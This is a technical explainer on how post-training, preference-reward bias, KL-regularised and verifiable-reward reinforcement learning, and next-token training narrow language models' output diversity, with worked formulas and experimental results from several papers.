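In the dessert example, the nine possible outputs, including the drinks, have an entropy of 1.645, which corresponds to about 5.2 effective answers. Each answer has two tokens, so the branching factor is exp(1.645 / 2), or about 2.3. The first step has 2.6 effective options and the second has 2.0 on average.

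Yang and colleagues tested base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, at 8 or 13 billion parameters and at 70 billion. The tasks were answering multiple-choice questions with written reasoning, writing without using banned words, writing news articles and stories, and continuing random strings. The team sampled 50 outputs per prompt at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. For long outputs, they estimated the entropy from the probabilities of the sampled tokens, because an exact calculation needs the whole next-token distribution at every step.

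Post-training typically reduced the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5. At the start of an answer, it could fall by as much as a factor of 10, from 12 to 1.2. Over five tokens, 12 options per token give about 250,000 possible openings, while 1.2 options give two or three. Post-training also affected the branching factor much more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

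This helps explain why changing the decoding settings often has little effect on a chatbot's output. On science and maths questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, Yang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and removed the top-p filter. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 63.5% for the 70B base model, but only from 78.5% to 75.9% for its post-trained version. However, accuracy still fell from 63.0% to 50.5% for the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B.

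The branching factor counts tokens rather than ideas, so two synonyms count as two branches even if they lead to the same story. A constant 1.2 options per step would allow about 80 million different 100-token texts, and most of them could be rewordings of one another. The measurements also come after top-p filtering, so a step where one token has 90% of the probability counts as having a single option.

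The prompts also differed, since only the post-trained models received theirs in the official chat format, which marks the text as a request. A base model may continue a plain prompt in many ways that don't answer it, and this adds to the model's branching factor.

### Narrowing within an answer

The branching factor usually falls as an answer gets longer, in both base and post-trained models. It fell even when the prompt was a random string, which has no meaning to narrow down.

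To find out why the branching factor falls during generation, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's output with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped where the continuation began, then fell again as the model's new text accumulated. This happened in both base and post-trained models, though the curve for one post-trained Qwen3 model was too noisy to interpret confidently. The decline therefore doesn't require post-training, but post-training lowers the starting level and makes the early fall steeper. Some decline is natural for any good predictor, because more context usually makes the next word easier to guess.

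Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mostly steers a model towards certain stylistic words, such as "Sure", and that these lead to narrow continuations already present in the base model. They tested this with nudging, in which the 70B base version of Llama 3 wrote the answers, but the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word whenever the base model's top token had a low probability. Most nudges came early. The branching factor then dropped quickly on general instructions and more slowly, though still clearly, on MMLU.

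The result fits their idea, but nudging the base model exactly where it is least certain removes some of the diversity in its outputs. A cleaner test would give the base model one fixed opening and no nudges after that.

### Two routes from the same base model

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on demonstrations. Preference optimisation follows, often by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model's own outputs, for example when a maths answer is correct.

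The stage that loses the most diversity varies between models. In the 7B version of OLMo 2, Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced the branching factor for stories by 42.3% and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13B version, DPO had the larger effect, at 25.6% compared with 14.9% for fine-tuning. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) also tested OLMo 2 7B, with predictions registered in advance and a measure that uses no embeddings, and found a significant drop in diversity at every stage.

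In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed two versions of Olmo 3 7B that went through the same training stages with different data. The Think version reasons before it answers, and its fine-tuning data include about 2.3 million reasoning traces from just two teacher models. The Instruct version answers directly and was trained on data from a wider range of sources. The team collected 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, maths and stories, and removed the reasoning before comparing answers. The table shows the average distance between answers' embeddings, as a percentage of the base model's.

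| After this stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38% | 62% |
| DPO | 34% | 39% |
| Reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that diversity collapses in Think at fine-tuning and in Instruct at DPO. Instruct's developers started from the fine-tuned Think model, whose diversity had already dropped to 38%, rather than from the base model. Fine-tuning on the broader data therefore raised diversity from 38% to 62%, and DPO then removed 23 points, most of that gain. The table shows a 38-point loss for Instruct at fine-tuning because the loss there is measured from the base model.

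This detail shows that further training can restore some of the lost diversity. It also means the two versions are less independent than they look. The datasets differ in several ways besides the number of sources, so the experiment can't show that having only two teachers caused Think's drop in diversity.

The reasoning format doesn't seem to cause the loss of diversity. Making the Think models skip their reasoning hardly changed the diversity of their final answers, although it lowered accuracy by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

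A third route, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. It kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. But the RL-Zero models solved only 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 93% for Think, so they also kept many of the base model's mistakes.

### Fine-tuning on broad and narrow data

If fine-tuning reproduces the diversity of its training data, varied data should make a repetitive chatbot more varied. Skobelev and colleagues tested this with four small post-trained models and answers from three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for one answer to a survey question. Before fine-tuning, two answers from the same model typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did for three of the models, while the fourth was already close to the human level.

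After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human answers, all four models came within 10% of the human rate on all three surveys. Smaller datasets could do harm. The model that had started near the human level rose to 2.2 times the human rate on one survey before it recovered. Two of the models initially wrote more varied computer programs than human programmers did, and fine-tuning reduced their diversity towards the human level.

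These results count against the idea that fine-tuning always reduces a model's output diversity. They don't show that the models gave the right answers, because two answers from a model that answers "yes" 80% of the time will agree as often as two answers from a group in which 80% answer "no".

At the other extreme, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models on deliberately one-sided data. The questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable options, one for each end of a cultural scale such as individualism to collectivism, and the training always favoured the same end. The models were choosing that side on nearly all new questions well before they finished the first pass through the data.

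With more training, the models also became worse at taking the other side when told to. In most of these failures, they could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested view. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning from human feedback also narrowed the range of default answers and made the models less responsive to instructions.

This is a problem for the idea that post-training only changes a model's choice of opening words, because a clear instruction should then be enough to bring the other answers back. But the models still had some of the knowledge. When Dierking and colleagues trained them further on recognition questions alone, much of the ability to take the other side returned, while the default answers mostly stayed the same. Real post-training mixes many goals and is rarely this one-sided, so the experiment shows what can happen under strong pressure but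 doesn't measure how much a typical chatbot has lost.

### New words for similar content

Karouzos and colleagues argue that the models lose variety in meaning rather than wording. Across all tasks, the average embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct, and the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. A measure of distinct word sequences, however, stayed level or rose. On story prompts, Think's score for distinct wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

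Larger models show a similar loss. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 on stories that begin "Once upon a time". The post-trained models had much lower semantic diversity than the base models at sizes up to 72 billion parameters. In most tests, larger post-trained models were also less diverse than smaller ones. The paper proposes annotation-anchored training as a remedy.

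The evidence from Olmo 3 is weaker than the number of measures suggests. The embedding distance and the Vendi score use the same embeddings, so they aren't independent, and Su and colleagues advise against using average distance to measure diversity. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier that judges whether two texts contradict each other, and by that measure the post-trained models' stories still differed in what they claimed. Some of the lost distance may therefore be in tone, structure or topic rather than plot.

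The base model is also an imperfect standard. Its wording score of 0.23 means its stories repeated many phrases, so its high embedding distance doesn't necessarily come from 16 good, different stories.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers?

Wrong answers can differ from one another in many ways, so a model that makes fewer mistakes will often look less diverse. On GSM8K, the Olmo 3 base model was right 56% of the time and Olmo 3 Think was right 93% of the time. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured embedding distance twice for six tasks with checkable answers, once among all the answers and once among only the correct ones. If the distance falls by 0.20 among all answers and by 0.10 among correct ones, they would count half of the loss as real narrowing.

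| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable rules) | 83% |
| Three sets of maths problems | 57–64% |
| MBPP (programming) | 38% |
| HumanEval (programming) | under 10% |

On HumanEval, post-training mostly removed bugs. A comparison of the programs' structure suggests a greater loss of diversity, but the two figures compared, 0.53 for Think and 0.89 for the base model, come from different programming benchmarks.

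The best evidence for real narrowing comes from two models with equal accuracy. Think without its reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on maths both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse. Majority voting, which takes the most common of 16 answers, raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15%, compared with 7% for Think.

All of these figures are relative to the base model, so they leave out whatever it failed to learn from its training text. Wu and Farnia's gap of 8% to 12% is much smaller than the 62% to 66% that Think and Instruct lost, and post-training is probably the larger cause of sameness in chatbots. But nobody can yet add the two figures or calculate each stage's share, because the first describes two-token fragments of ordinary text and the second describes whole answers to requests.

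In creative writing, a judge model preferred the Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, so some of the variety lost in post-training must have been bad writing. How much is unknown, because no one has measured diversity among the good stories alone.

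## The same joke again: how preference data and rewards favour one answer

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) illustrate mode collapse with a chatbot that receives the same request for a joke about coffee five times. All five replies are the same pun, in which the coffee files a police report because it "got mugged". Many other jokes are just as good, so the removal of bad answers can't explain the repetition. Zhang and colleagues trace it to the people who judge the answers.

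### A bias towards familiar text

In preference training, people score or compare a model's answers, and developers usually fit a reward model, a network that predicts these judgements. Zhang and colleagues argue that raters tend to prefer conventional text even when a less familiar answer is equally good. They call this typicality bias and base it on older findings in psychology that people come to like things they have seen often and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. A familiar joke would then score slightly higher than a new one of the same quality.

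To put this into a formula, they measure how typical a text is by its probability under the base model, π_ref. The reward for an answer *y* is

r(*y*) = u(*y*) + α ln π_ref(*y*)

where u is the true quality of the answer and α is the strength of the bias.

They estimated α from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and correctness rating, the more probable answer tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

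This is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but familiarity may not be the reason. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and a clear answer may be both more probable and more helpful, so part of α may reflect real quality. The estimate also uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total log-probability of the answer. Putting 0.57 into the equations below therefore wouldn't show how much diversity a chatbot has lost.

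### From a small bias to a dominant answer

Reinforcement learning on these rewards usually tries to maximise

J(π) = average of r(*y*) over answers from π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training. The KL divergence grows as π moves away from the base model, and the coefficient β sets how much this costs. To find the best π, define the distribution

π*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) × exp(r(*y*)/β) / Z

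where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r = β (ln π* − ln π_ref + ln Z). When this replaces r in the objective, the terms with π_ref cancel, leaving

J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the only optimal solution. DPO is based on the same formula.

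Z also cancels when one compares two answers:

π*(*y*₁) / π*(*y*₂) = π_ref(*y*₁) / π_ref(*y*₂) × exp((r(*y*₁) − r(*y*₂)) / β)

With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds by exp(5), or about 148. If two jokes were equally likely in the base model, the one with the higher reward would end up with 99.3% of their combined probability.

Typicality bias creates this kind of gap between equally good answers. Putting the biased reward into the formula for π* turns exp(α ln π_ref / β) into π_ref to the power α/β, so

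π*(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(*y*)/β)

The last factor is the same for all answers of equal quality, so their probabilities are proportional to the base distribution raised to the power 1 + α/β. Suppose α is four times β, which makes the power 5, and a base model gives four equally good coffee jokes the probabilities below.

| Joke | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The mugged coffee | 0.40 | 0.79 |
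| Espresso | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Latte | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Cold brew | 0.10 | 0.001 |

The effective number of jokes falls from 3.6 to 1.8. The chance that five requests all produce the mugged coffee joke rises from 1% to 30%, although no rater thought it was much better than the others.

Mathematically, this is the same as sampling whole answers at a temperature of 0.2. A user can't simply reverse it by raising the temperature, because decoders apply temperature to one token at a time. Zhang and colleagues instead propose prompting the model to list several jokes with their probabilities.

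### Whether a KL penalty prevents collapse

Papers seem to disagree about whether the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) states in an appendix that it does. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues nearly the opposite. Both papers start from the same optimum, π*.

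Juneja and colleagues wanted a model that writes many kinds of reasoning errors, so that a second model could learn to detect them. They prove that every answer with some probability in the base model keeps some probability in π*, because an exponential is always positive. But that probability can be tiny. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as common, and at that value a reward gap of only 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward answer by more than 10⁴³. Juneja and colleagues also note that the distribution concentrates on the highest rewards when the coefficient is small.

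The two papers therefore define collapse differently. For Juneja and colleagues, a model has collapsed if some answers have become impossible. For GX-Chen and colleagues, it has collapsed unless all the high-reward answers have a high probability. The second definition is closer to what a user would notice, because every answer can keep some probability while one answer has nearly all of it.

If two answers have the same reward, the exponential factor in the odds is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the base model, whatever the value of β. This applies to correct answers in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program typically gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, a correct solution that was 15 times as likely as another before training is still 15 times as likely afterwards.

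Real training runs often do worse than this. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The optimum would have kept the base model's ratio, so unless that ratio was already extreme, something in training must have widened the gap. A run that settled on 2 would have reversed the base model's preference.

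Their remedy adds β × (ln π_ref(*z*) − ln π_ref(*y*)) to the reward of every good answer *y*, where *z* is the good answer that the base model finds most probable. This reverses typicality bias. α becomes −β, so the power 1 + α/β becomes zero and all good answers should end up equally likely. In many of the corrected runs, the model wrote 1 and 2 about equally often. The gain was smaller on open-ended prompts with Qwen3-1.7B. The better of two versions averaged 4.62 distinct answers, compared with 3.96 for ordinary training and 4.01 for the base model, but embedding diversity did not improve.

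### Winner-take-all training

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, explain how training can widen a gap that the reward leaves alone. In RLVR, the model writes a group of answers to each question, a program checks them, and the update makes the correct ones more likely. A solution that appears more often in the group gets more of this reinforcement, and then appears more often still.

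Their mathematical model gives each distinct solution its own score and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Let P be the total probability of a correct answer. Raising the score of a correct solution *i* by a small amount raises P at the rate πᵢ × (1 − P), so the update for each solution is proportional to its current probability. For two correct solutions *i* and *j*, apart from a factor that only sets the speed,

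rate of change of ln(πᵢ/πⱼ) = (1 − P) × (πᵢ − πⱼ)

The right-hand side is positive whenever *i* is ahead. For example, a model might start with two correct solutions at 30% and 20% and one wrong answer at 50%, so the leading solution has 60% of the probability on correct answers. Under these dynamics, its share rises to 83% by the time the model is 99% accurate, and to 93% at 99.9%. The drift slows as errors disappear, because of the factor 1 − P, but with unlimited training the leader's share approaches 100%. The KL-regularised optimum would have left it at 60%.

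A solution that has become rare is also hard to recover. If its probability is one in a thousand, a group of 16 answers has a 1.6% chance of containing it, and if none of them contains it, the update can't reinforce it directly.

The derivation ignores the fact that solutions in a real network share parameters, so training on one can raise or lower the probability of another. It also omits the KL penalty, entropy bonuses, clipping and the optimiser, and treats training as a smooth flow of average updates. It predicts the direction of the change but not its size.

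The missing KL penalty can matter a great deal. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, built a toy problem with 100 actions and two separate regions of equal reward. GRPO, a standard algorithm for RLVR, covered both regions whenever β, the weight on the KL penalty, was positive. Self-distillation covered only one region at every β. In this method, the model is given one of its own correct answers and uses it to grade the others token by token. The grades favour answers similar to the one it was given, which is usually a common one, so even the optimum of self-distillation is narrower than the base model.

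#### Counting solutions before and after training

To test their account, d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a set of problems with many solutions in five areas: graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles, Python, algebra and choosing ingredients under constraints. The program that checks an answer also identifies which solution it is, so ModeBench needs no embedding or judge model. Diversity is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions.

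Training Qwen2.5-3B with three RLVR algorithms in each area, five times each, reduced diversity in 14 of the 15 combinations of algorithm and area. In Python, the base model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way, but after training with one of the algorithms it did so for as few as 22.

Leading models also show little variety on these problems. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured graphs correctly in all 1,024 attempts, eight for each of 128 problems, but produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem. On Python problems with several hundred known solutions, 512 attempts found between one and four. The team couldn't tell whether RLVR was the cause, because it had no earlier versions of these models to compare.

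In a further experiment, the team stored one checked example of each solution the model had found and trained on all of them equally, so a rare solution no longer had to turn up again by chance. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, this replay raised diversity from 0.004 to 0.376, and the share of problems solved within eight attempts from 44% to 75%. It added 2.4% to the learner's running time. Ordinary training with 50% more samples, through longer runs or larger groups, left diversity at 0.013 or below.

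Diversity still rose to 0.218 when the team stored only the first solution for each problem, although the mathematical model predicts that rehearsing a single solution makes it more dominant. More than half of the benefit must therefore come from something the model omits, perhaps the shared parameters.

The team also tested different strengths of a KL penalty. With a stronger penalty (larger β), the model kept more diversity but solved fewer problems. On average, replay gave a better combination of the two, but the penalty did better in Python and in the ingredient problems, where the base model's answers were already diverse.

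### When the model can't represent the optimum

A KL penalty has another weakness when rewards are binary. A model that always gives the same correct answer and one that spreads over all the correct answers both have an average reward of 1, so average reward alone can't distinguish them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that the penalty should resolve this tie well. As β approaches zero, π* approaches the base model with the wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled, which loses no diversity among correct answers.

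The difficulty is that a real network may be unable to represent this distribution. Removing the wrong answers can require each token to depend on earlier ones in ways that the network can't reproduce exactly. Training then has to choose among the distributions that it can represent, and for any two of these,

difference in J = difference in validity − β × difference in KL from the base model

If β is 0.001, one extra percentage point of validity raises the score by 0.01. Giving up 999 of 1,000 equally likely correct answers increases the KL divergence by about 7, which lowers the score by only 0.007. A model that always repeats one correct answer would therefore score higher than one that spreads evenly over all 1,000 but is right only 99% of the time. The repetitive model is also much easier to represent, since it only has to memorise one sequence.

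Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which holds for nine of the 27 possible sequences. The model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so the last choice can't depend directly on the first. Training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222 at β = 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone at β = 0.1.

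The model's limits explain only part of this. If it is always right, it can produce at most three sequences, because the middle token has to identify the first. But a mixture of 000, 111 and 222 is just as valid as 000 alone and closer to the base model, so it has a higher J at every β. Training must have failed to find this mixture. Dymetman also found that a model with no such limit still collapsed at small β when it started from the base distribution, which also suggests that the training process contributes to the collapse. He presents the general argument as a qualitative prediction, and the toy example supports it best for the loss of the first six sequences.

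### Dividing the reward by frequency

If common solutions crowd out others because they get more reinforcement, reducing the reward for each copy should prevent this. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) tests this with inverse probability scaling, which divides the reward for an outcome by its current probability. In the paper's simplified model, the probabilities then settle in proportion to the rewards, so outcomes with equal rewards become equally likely.

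In practice, the method estimates an outcome's probability from its share of the group and sets a floor on that estimate to prevent extreme multipliers. In a group of 16 with a floor of 0.2, the reward for a correct solution is multiplied by 2 if the solution appears eight times and by 5 if it appears once.

They added this to GRPO and tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark with a known, finite list of admissible answers for every problem. The table shows coverage, averaged over five runs.

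| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean rules that fit the observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

A small grid experiment tests the mechanism more directly. Two end points had the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only seven to the other. Under ordinary training, the policy reached both at first, then almost always ended at the one with 35 paths. With scaling, it continued to reach both often. It still used only a few of the paths to each end point, so scaling preserved diversity only in the outcomes it counted.

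The method's main drawback for language is that someone has to decide when two answers are the same outcome, which is easy for a causal graph and hard for a joke. The frequency estimates are also noisy. On the causal task, coverage ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% across 15 combinations of group size and floor, without a clear pattern, and the figure in the table comes from the best combination. Even the worst was slightly above ordinary GRPO.

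Graded rewards create a different problem. If ten answers have a reward of 1 and a thousand have a reward of 0.1, a model that samples answers in proportion to their reward would give a mediocre answer 91% of the time.

Sinha and colleagues also report large gains in a search for drug molecules, but their baseline looks weak. On one task, scaling raised the number of molecules above a strict reward threshold from 418 to 1,580. GX-Chen and colleagues got 1,614 from the baseline alone, using the same baseline algorithm, task and threshold. The set-ups may differ in other ways, so the HypoSpace results are better evidence. Sinha and colleagues also call collapse inevitable, which is too strong once there is a KL penalty, because the penalty changes the objective and its optimum.

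### Rewarding a set of answers

Multi-answer reinforcement learning trains a model to give several answers in one reply. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to reason once and then give three different answers. The reward is the number of correct answers in the set, and a separate formatting reward encourages the model to make them distinct, so repeating the most likely answer is no longer rewarded.

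On DDXPlus, a set of medical cases in which several diagnoses can fit the symptoms, the team compared 30 replies from a model trained to give one answer with ten sets of three diagnoses from the new model. The single-answer model gave about four different diagnoses per case, and the new model gave about eight. The new model also used 56% as many tokens for the same number of answers, since it didn't repeat its reasoning for each one.

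Training the model to give sets of answers helped more than just asking for them. When Puri and colleagues asked the single-answer model for three diagnoses, its score for correct answers per set rose from 0.62 to 0.67. Training on sets raised it to 0.79. But the first diagnosis in the set was correct in only 42% of cases, compared with 50% for a reply from the single-answer model, so a user who reads only the first is worse off.

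On MBPP, a set of programming problems, the number of correct programs per set of three rose from 0.98 to 1.35, and accuracy on the first program rose from 29% to 49%. This comparison overstates the gain from the new method, because the untrained model already reached 34% when asked for three programs. The diversity score also overstates variety, because it counts two programs as different if their syntax trees differ. In one of the paper's examples, two of the three "different" programs solve the problem the same way, by converting both numbers to text and comparing the lengths.

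The sets also overlap. Ten sets of three contain 30 answers, but on DDXPlus only about eight were distinct, so most sets must have shared diagnoses with others. A reward for distinct answers within one reply does not reward differences between replies.

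## Sibling triplets: next-token myopia and multi-token training

Preference data and rewards can't explain the narrowing that Wu and Farnia measured in base models. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) look for a cause in the next-token objective, which almost all base models share. They argue that training a model to predict one token at a time teaches it to complete answers, but does little to teach it to make the choice that an answer should start from.

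One of their examples is the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but the riddle's writer had to think of it first and then find two unrelated things, shoes and spies, that both lead to it. The choice of "sneakers" is the plan, a high-level decision that researchers write as a latent variable *z*. A model that works this way draws a plan at random and then writes an answer to fit it, so different plans give different answers.

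### Four tasks and a creativity score

Nobody can list all the good riddles or check whether a model copied one from the internet. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore replaced riddles with short artificial sequences that a program can check, and trained models on known examples of them.

- **Sibling discovery.** A hidden family graph has several parents, each with its own children. A valid answer names two children of the same parent and then the parent.
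- **Triangle discovery.** A hidden network has 999 nodes. A valid answer names three nodes that are all linked to one another. A third of the training examples are triangles and the rest are single links.
- **Circle construction.** The model writes nine links in shuffled order, and the links must join nine nodes into one closed ring.
- **Line construction.** The links must form a chain with two loose ends.

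In the two discovery tasks, the model isn't given the graph as input and has to learn it from the examples. The construction tasks need no stored facts, but the model has to invent a new arrangement. Two circles count as the same answer if they have the same shuffling, even if their node names differ.

The creativity score is

creativity = (number of different valid outputs that are not in the training data) / (number of outputs)

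Suppose a model writes eight triplets. Three are invalid, two are copies of training examples, and one repeats another output. The remaining two count, so the score is 2/8, or 0.25. The score combines validity, repetition and copying in one number, so it is easy to misread as a measure of diversity.

### How the siblings give the parent away

In a family graph of 100 parents with 20 children each, the simplest way to produce a triplet is to choose a parent at random and then draw two of its children. This requires knowing only the 100 × 20 = 2,000 parent-child links.

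Ordinary training makes this rule hard to find because it uses teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token from the true earlier tokens. When the model predicts the parent, both siblings are already in its input, so it only needs to look up the parent they share. Nagarajan and colleagues call this shortcut a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its trainer.

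The lookup is easy, so the model learns it early. Its error on the last token, the parent, then falls to almost zero, and that token stops contributing to training. Because the parent was the part of the example that revealed the plan, training no longer pushes the model to choose a parent before it writes the first child.

The model still has to predict the second sibling from the first, and without using the parent to plan, it must learn pair by pair which children go together. There are 100 × 20 × 20 = 40,000 such pairs, or 38,000 if no child is paired with itself. For *m* parents with *n* children each, the number of facts to learn rises from about *m*·*n* to about *m*·*n*².

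The difference is larger in the experiments. The default graph had five parents with 500 children each, so it had 2,500 links but about 1.25 million pairs. Each child appeared about 40 times in the largest model's 50,000 training examples, but those examples contained only about 4% of the pairs.

This count is an informal argument, and it probably overstates how many pairs a learner needs to see. It treats every pair as a separate fact, but if A and B are siblings, and B and C are siblings, then A and C must be too. A learner that used this rule could recover the families from far fewer pairs.

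The argument also doesn't show that next-token prediction is unable to represent the answer. By the chain rule, a perfect next-token predictor would give every child an equal chance in first place, every sibling an equal chance in second place, and the right parent a probability of 1. Enough data should lead a model there, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap between training methods to shrink as the training set grows. Their claim is that next-token learning is inefficient, not that it is impossible. (This is a claim about training. A decoder can also be myopic, if it picks a token without regard to what must follow.)

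Raghunathan, a co-author of the paper, went further in a later conference talk, *The Creative Limits of Next-token Prediction*, calling standard autoregression "fundamentally myopic" and saying that next-token learning fails to plan in these tasks. The experiments are better evidence that next-token learning is slow and wasteful than that it is fundamentally limited.

### Changing the order of the tokens

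The shortcut would do no harm if the parent came first in each training example, because the model would choose a parent and each child would follow from it by a simple rule. When Nagarajan and colleagues put the parent first, the creativity score of next-token training rose, as expected from their argument.

However, it stayed far below the score of a multi-token model trained on the original order, and the multi-token method scored even higher when the parent came first. The parent's late position therefore explains only part of the gap.

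Reordering can't help in the other three tasks. The corners of a triangle all play the same role, so no corner is a natural starting point. Moving the last link of a shuffled list to the front gives another shuffled list, so the model would train on the same data as before. The shortcut remains available in every order. In a circle of nine links, for instance, the first eight determine the ninth, so a model can fill it in without having learned how to choose the first eight. This is a problem for proposals to repair next-token prediction by permuting the tokens.

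### The path-star task

The shortcut argument comes from earlier work on a task with only one right answer. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) gave models a star-shaped graph, in which several paths of equal length lead from a central node. The input lists all the links in random order, then names the centre and a goal at the end of one path. The model must write the path from the centre to the goal.

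Only the first step is difficult, because it requires knowing which path ends at the goal. Once the model has the first node, it can find each later node by following a single link. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) explains that a model can predict these later nodes without learning anything about the graph's structure.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, GPT-2 Large, and Mamba (which has a different architecture) on 200,000 examples. The models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they chose the right path about as often as random guessing would, so their accuracy was about 20% on a star with five paths.

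To check for the shortcut, the researchers gave the models a random first node and let them continue. The models nearly always followed the path from that node to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

The first node doesn't teach the model to plan because training has no partial success to build on. To predict that node correctly, the model has to trace the path back from the goal through a chain of lookups, and a method that gets even one lookup wrong scores no better than a guess. Bachmann and Nagarajan show that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to find the right combination of lookups grows exponentially with the length of the path.

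Writing the path backwards removed the difficulty because each node has only one link towards the centre. Even models trained from scratch then solved the task.

The path-star result is more dramatic than the sibling result, since next-token training failed completely on the stars but learned the siblings, though badly. However, the path-star result concerns accuracy and is not direct evidence about diversity. The sibling task shows that the shortcut can matter even when the model needs to look only two tokens ahead, which must be common in ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan also suspect, but did not test, that models learn to write contrived plots for the same reason, since a writer may have to settle a story's backstory before writing the conflict, even when the conflict comes first on the page.

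### Training without the earlier tokens

One way to remove the shortcut is to hide the tokens that make it possible. In teacherless training, a meaningless dummy token replaces every answer token in the input, and the model has to predict the whole answer from the prompt. The two losses differ only in what the model can see:

next-token loss = −Σ ln p(*s*ᵢ | prompt, *s*₁ … *s*ᵢ₋₁)

teacherless loss = −Σ ln p(*s*ᵢ | prompt, dummy tokens)

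This was too hard on most of the stars, where the models couldn't fit even the training data. On some of the easier stars, they fit the training data and solved new graphs as well. GPT-2 Large became accurate first on the nodes nearest the goal, which suggests that it had learned to work backwards.

Nagarajan and colleagues combined the two losses. The teacherless loss made up half of the total in the discovery tasks and three quarters in the construction tasks. At test time, the models generated one token at a time as usual, so each prediction could depend on the tokens before it. If the models had predicted the tokens independently, the two children would often have had different parents.

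These tasks have no prompt, and the dummy tokens are the same for every example, so the teacherless loss on its own could teach a model only how often each token appears in each position. In the main experiments, however, a random string came before every training example, which gave the model something from which to predict a particular answer.

Discrete diffusion avoids the fixed order. During training, some or all of the tokens are masked, and the model learns to restore them. Sometimes the parent is visible and the model must predict the children, which is the useful direction in the sibling task. To generate text, the model starts with every position masked and fills them in over many steps. Nagarajan and colleagues treat diffusion training as another multi-token objective.

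### Results on the four tasks

With Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter open model from Google, teacherless training clearly raised the creativity score on all four tasks. On the sibling and triangle tasks, the score was nearly five times as high as with next-token training. The researchers had chosen the learning rate to suit next-token training, and tuning it for teacherless training increased the gap.

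Among the smaller models, a diffusion model with 90 million parameters beat a GPT-2 model of similar size on every task, by up to five times. Diffusion also did better in a comparison at about 400 million parameters. Teacherless training improved the smaller GPT-2 model only slightly or not at all. Bachmann and Nagarajan had also found the teacherless objective hard to optimise, so a small model may be unable to benefit from it.

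The Gemma results held up fairly well across changes in batch size, training length and task difficulty. Most exceptions were in line construction, which seems to suit next-token training best.

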